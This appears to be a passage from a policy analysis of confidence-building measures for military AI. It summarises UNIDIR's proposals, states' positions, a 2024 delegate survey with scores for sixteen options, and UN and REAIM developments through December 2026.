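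The two reports could both be right, since an exchange can be well designed and still suffer from poor participation. But that poor participation weakens the case for measures that rely on states to report on themselves, such as publishing their legal review procedures and testing practice. AI changes quickly, so a detailed form would soon be out of date. A few short questions that a small ministry could answer every year might produce more information than a detailed questionnaire that most governments ignore.

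But governments can't simply avoid self-reporting. Outsiders have great difficulty observing a state's cyber capabilities, and UNIDIR's experts called self-reporting the cornerstone of the multilateral talks on cyber security. They considered participation in the UN's cyber working group a CBM in itself. Many of the technicians who handle cyber incidents complained that the diplomats were giving a new name to standards that had existed for years. The same complaint could arise over AI, where engineers already have safety standards from civilian industry, so Puscas suggests that the expert exchanges build on those standards.

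In outer space, governments struggled to balance openness against national security, and their efforts to agree on how to implement measures stalled. Commercial operators, who had investments to protect, began to define good practice on their own. Companies could do the same for military AI if governments took too long, and their rules would reflect their own interests.

Scientific exchange has a mixed history too. The Biological Weapons Convention once had a measure to promote contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research, but its parties deleted it in 2011. Knowing why they did so would help advocates of Track II exchanges on AI.

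### UNIDIR's follow-up in 2026

UNIDIR returned to the cyber precedent in September 2026 with *From Cyberspace to AI*, which examines what future discussions of military AI could learn from talks on the security of information technology, including on accountability and confidence building. Those talks produced the 11 voluntary norms mentioned earlier. The norms include protecting critical infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's guide *UN Cyber norms*. In the final report of the UN OEWG, the cyber working group that finished in 2025, states reaffirmed that they could develop additional norms over time.

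For an air-defence commander with a drone overhead, the global directory of contact points that states created in the cyber talks is a more useful model than norms, which would not help. The working group also proposed table-top exercises to practise using the directory. A similar directory for military AI would supply what the ten measures lack, but it would have to work faster, because a drone can cross a border in seconds, while a cyber intrusion may unfold over days.

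The other follow-up concerns the first measure on the list. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published in October, cover technical, legal and political considerations for security and defence. UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) preceded them, and its author thanked Persi Paoli. At that stage, UNIDIR found that only a handful of national strategy documents had a section on security and defence, and even fewer dealt specifically with the subject.

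The guidelines make the measure easier for governments with little expertise, but their value to a neighbour depends on what those governments then write. Puscas warned in 2024 that national strategies do not by themselves build trust between adversaries or open channels of communication, and do not settle how states would handle an incident. A defence ministry could address part of that problem by naming in its strategy the office that a foreign government should call when one of the ministry's drones goes astray.

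## How states received the proposals

Governments had taken positions on CBMs before UNIDIR asked for their views. In the GGE on LAWS, the states that favoured CBMs disagreed about whether the measures should accompany a treaty on autonomous weapons, help prepare for one or be pursued independently. Puscas, who collected the main statements from 2022 and 2023, found that what states said about CBMs matched their wider positions in the talks.

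### Before a treaty, beside it or without it

In 2022 ten delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol on autonomous weapons and insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding instrument. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, said the same in a paper that Venezuela submitted on its behalf. Their caution is understandable, since a government that dislikes legal limits could cite its voluntary measures as a reason not to negotiate.

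Pakistan went further in March 2023, arguing that transparency and confidence-building get their meaning from the binding rules they complement. For example, if a state announces that it has deployed an autonomous weapon near a border, its neighbour can judge whether the state is keeping its word only if a treaty limits such deployments.

Türkiye preferred to go step by step and prioritise CBMs, to create better conditions for progress in the talks. The United Kingdom said that a treaty "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement" for reducing risks and building confidence. It added that CBMs would not rule out a treaty, and that states would still need CBMs to implement one. Russia's 2022 working paper only refers to the role of CBMs in regional and global collective security.

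Britain and Pakistan both expect CBMs to work alongside a treaty if there is one, but they disagree about how much CBMs are worth in the meantime. Each side can cite a precedent. The voluntary measures agreed at Helsinki were followed by stricter ones at Stockholm, which supports Türkiye's order. In the UN's cyber talks, however, states have accepted voluntary norms and a directory of contact points but have never moved on to a treaty.

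### Behind closed doors in May 2024

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups to discuss CBMs for AI and the ten proposed measures. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This let delegates speak more freely, but readers of Puscas's summary can't tell whether a remark came from a major military power or a country with no military AI.

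The delegates generally thought confidence-building measures suited AI because they are flexible and can start a dialogue before anyone regulates it. Some saw a common interest in gaining "some certainty" about the technology. Delegates disagreed about where the dialogue should take place.

Some delegates favoured starting regionally, partly because regional CBMs have worked well in cyber security. Some also pointed out that select states had already launched AI initiatives outside the UN, and questioned whether the UN should be the main forum. Others replied that small groups would each develop their own understanding of standards and risk, which would be "impossible" to turn into a common one later. They also feared that, without global norms, malicious actors would move to countries with no constraints. On the whole, delegates saw regional and global talks as complementary.

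Romansky and Miotto both favour starting from regional experience, Romansky with lessons from the European Union and Miotto with the Vienna Document. Neither model includes China, but the Vienna Document is closer to the original purpose of CBMs, because it covers countries that regard one another as possible enemies, while most EU members are military allies. Several delegates also recalled that CBMs have usually been agreements between adversaries.

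The choice of forum probably depends on the measure. Two neighbours can set up a contact point or discuss stray drones without asking anyone else. Controls against the spread of dangerous software need to cover many more countries, since a single country without them could supply it to others.

The delegates also raised the lack of an agreed definition of AI. Others pointed to outer space, where states developed CBMs without defining a space weapon and before anyone had fully militarised space. The comparison is fair for measures such as dialogues, but less helpful for a limit on particular uses, because a government can't tell whether it is complying until it knows what the limit covers.

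Delegates also complained that talk of CBMs can exaggerate the dangers of AI and neglect its benefits. They said military AI improves battlefield awareness and could protect civilians, and they mentioned AI's importance for economic development. They did not object to discussing security, but wanted to address specific risks, such as malicious use.

Several participants saw the gap between the states leading in AI and the rest as an obstacle to trust. They wanted countries of the Global South, and countries that do not develop the technology, to participate fully. Training would help these governments carry out CBMs and influence their content. That influence matters because, according to one argument at the workshop, some CBMs may eventually become legally binding.

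Delegates also suggested reporting incidents or creating a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. UNIDIR's list had no separate measure for this, so delegates could not show how much support the idea had when they scored the list.

### How delegates scored the measures

The survey divided the ten measures into 16 options. Delegates scored each option for acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and for impact, meaning the positive effect they expected. Both scales ran from 1 (none) through 2 (low) and 3 (moderate) to 4 (high). The table gives the average scores, starting with the most acceptable option.

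| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share advice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote Track II exchanges | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military dialogues on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold military dialogues on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
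| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on limits for particular applications | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish the main steps of legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
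| Create a new international mechanism on safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a new expert group on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 options averaged at least "moderate" for acceptability, so the delegates were broadly favourable. But 12 of the averages are close together, between 3.0 and 3.5, and Puscas does not state how many delegates voted. If 20 did, a difference of 0.1 could mean that two of them chose one step higher on the scale. She warns that the results illustrate one consultation and that a larger group might have answered differently.

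The gap between a national strategy (3.7) and a new expert group (2.5) is large enough to take seriously, but the options in the middle of the table are too close together to rank reliably.

The scores suggest that delegates liked talking about dangerous uses but were more hesitant about restricting them. Puscas goes too far in seeing a "strong preference" for addressing high-risk areas, especially through military dialogues and work against proliferation. Dialogues on escalation came second for expected impact, but five options scored higher for acceptability. Limits on particular applications and the code of conduct also deal with high-risk areas, and both finished in the lower half for acceptability.

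Delegates expected limits on particular applications to have the greatest impact, but ranked them eleventh for acceptability. National strategies showed the reverse pattern. These rankings fit Persi Paoli and colleagues' judgement that softer tools have better short-term prospects, but they also suggest that governments may choose the tools they expect to achieve less. Military dialogues scored well on both scales, which makes them the best compromise.

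Publishing good practice in testing would require little of states, so its acceptability score of 3.5 seems to be weak evidence against Marijan's doubt that they will share how they certify their systems. Publishing even the main steps of legal reviews, a more definite request, scored only 3.0.

### What the scores can't explain

Puscas also suggests, usually tentatively, why delegates voted as they did. National strategies may have done well because they were politically easy to adopt and many states still lacked one. Limits on applications may have lost support because they imply a political commitment. Delegates may have preferred training legal reviewers to publishing review procedures because states don't like to disclose their processes. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not record delegates' reasons.

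Puscas thinks some governments may have given the code of conduct a low score because promoting it could weaken their campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government that wanted no red lines at all could have given it the same score. The average score doesn't show which reason a government had, although a negotiator would need to make a completely different offer in each case.

Her explanation for the low scores of new institutions has better support. At the workshop, delegates warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions" and called for a balance between too many forums and too few. Small delegations struggle to attend the existing meetings. Even so, some respondents scored new mechanisms highly, and some delegates thought parallel processes might be unavoidable.

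The definition of acceptability also allowed delegates who personally welcomed a measure to score it low because they expected other governments to block it. Comments at the workshop suggest that this happened, as participants said that most of the measures were desirable in theory but that their answers reflected what was feasible at the time. The scores are therefore partly forecasts of what other governments would do, and they do not commit any government to a measure.

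Puscas concludes that states want to advance discussion of CBMs and disagree mainly about how far to commit themselves. This is a fair account of the states that took part, but they had all accepted an invitation to discuss the subject. The later UN votes and meetings were open to every member, so they are a stricter test of whether the conclusion applies to states in general.

### From the first resolution to the Geneva meeting

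In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Governments submitted their views by April 2025, and the Secretary-General published a report that June. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that it was the first report by a Secretary-General on the subject.

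The Netherlands and South Korea introduced their second resolution that autumn. Presenting it in committee, the Dutch delegate called on countries to stay "engaged, cooperative and forward looking", according to a United Nations transcript. The main practical step was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals and next steps. UNODA would support the meeting and write a factual summary.

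The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations record lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

The American vote was a reversal, since the United States had launched the 2023 political declaration on responsible military use and voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected in 2025 that the new text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution itself created no rules, so the delegation was objecting to where the talks might lead. A government with that objection can still exchange information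 directly with a rival, so the vote does not amount to a rejection of CBMs, but it does make the UN a less promising place to agree on them.

The Assembly also demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. This resembles a constraint measure, but it would build confidence between rivals only if the nuclear-armed states themselves accepted the limit.

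The Geneva meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants heard about decision support software and targeting software such as Maven, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation.

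Participants considered a range of responses, including confidence-building measures, information exchanges, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and a binding ban on AI in targeting. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most agreed that further consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked governments to spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next.

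### What states had agreed by December 2026

Outside the UN, 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026 endorsed a set of principles that encourage states to share information about their national oversight of military AI where security allows. This comes close to a transparency measure, though each government decides what to share. The United States and China, whose disclosures would matter most to each other, did not endorse the principles.

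The talks on autonomous weapons moved further. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the deal and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

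Supporters of a treaty therefore got a drafting process, but no promise that it would produce law. The instrument could still include CBMs, but only for autonomous weapons.

On military AI more widely, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Such regular talks resemble the new expert group that delegates had ranked last in 2024. Delegates at the workshop may have objected more to the cost and formality of another UN body than to meeting again.

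By early December 2026, UN member states had not agreed on a confidence-building measure specifically for military AI. They had no shared form for disclosing policies, no directory of contacts and no duty to give notice of incidents. Many delegations in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems regard taking part in talks as a confidence-building measure, and by that standard the Geneva meeting would count, though the United States did not attend.
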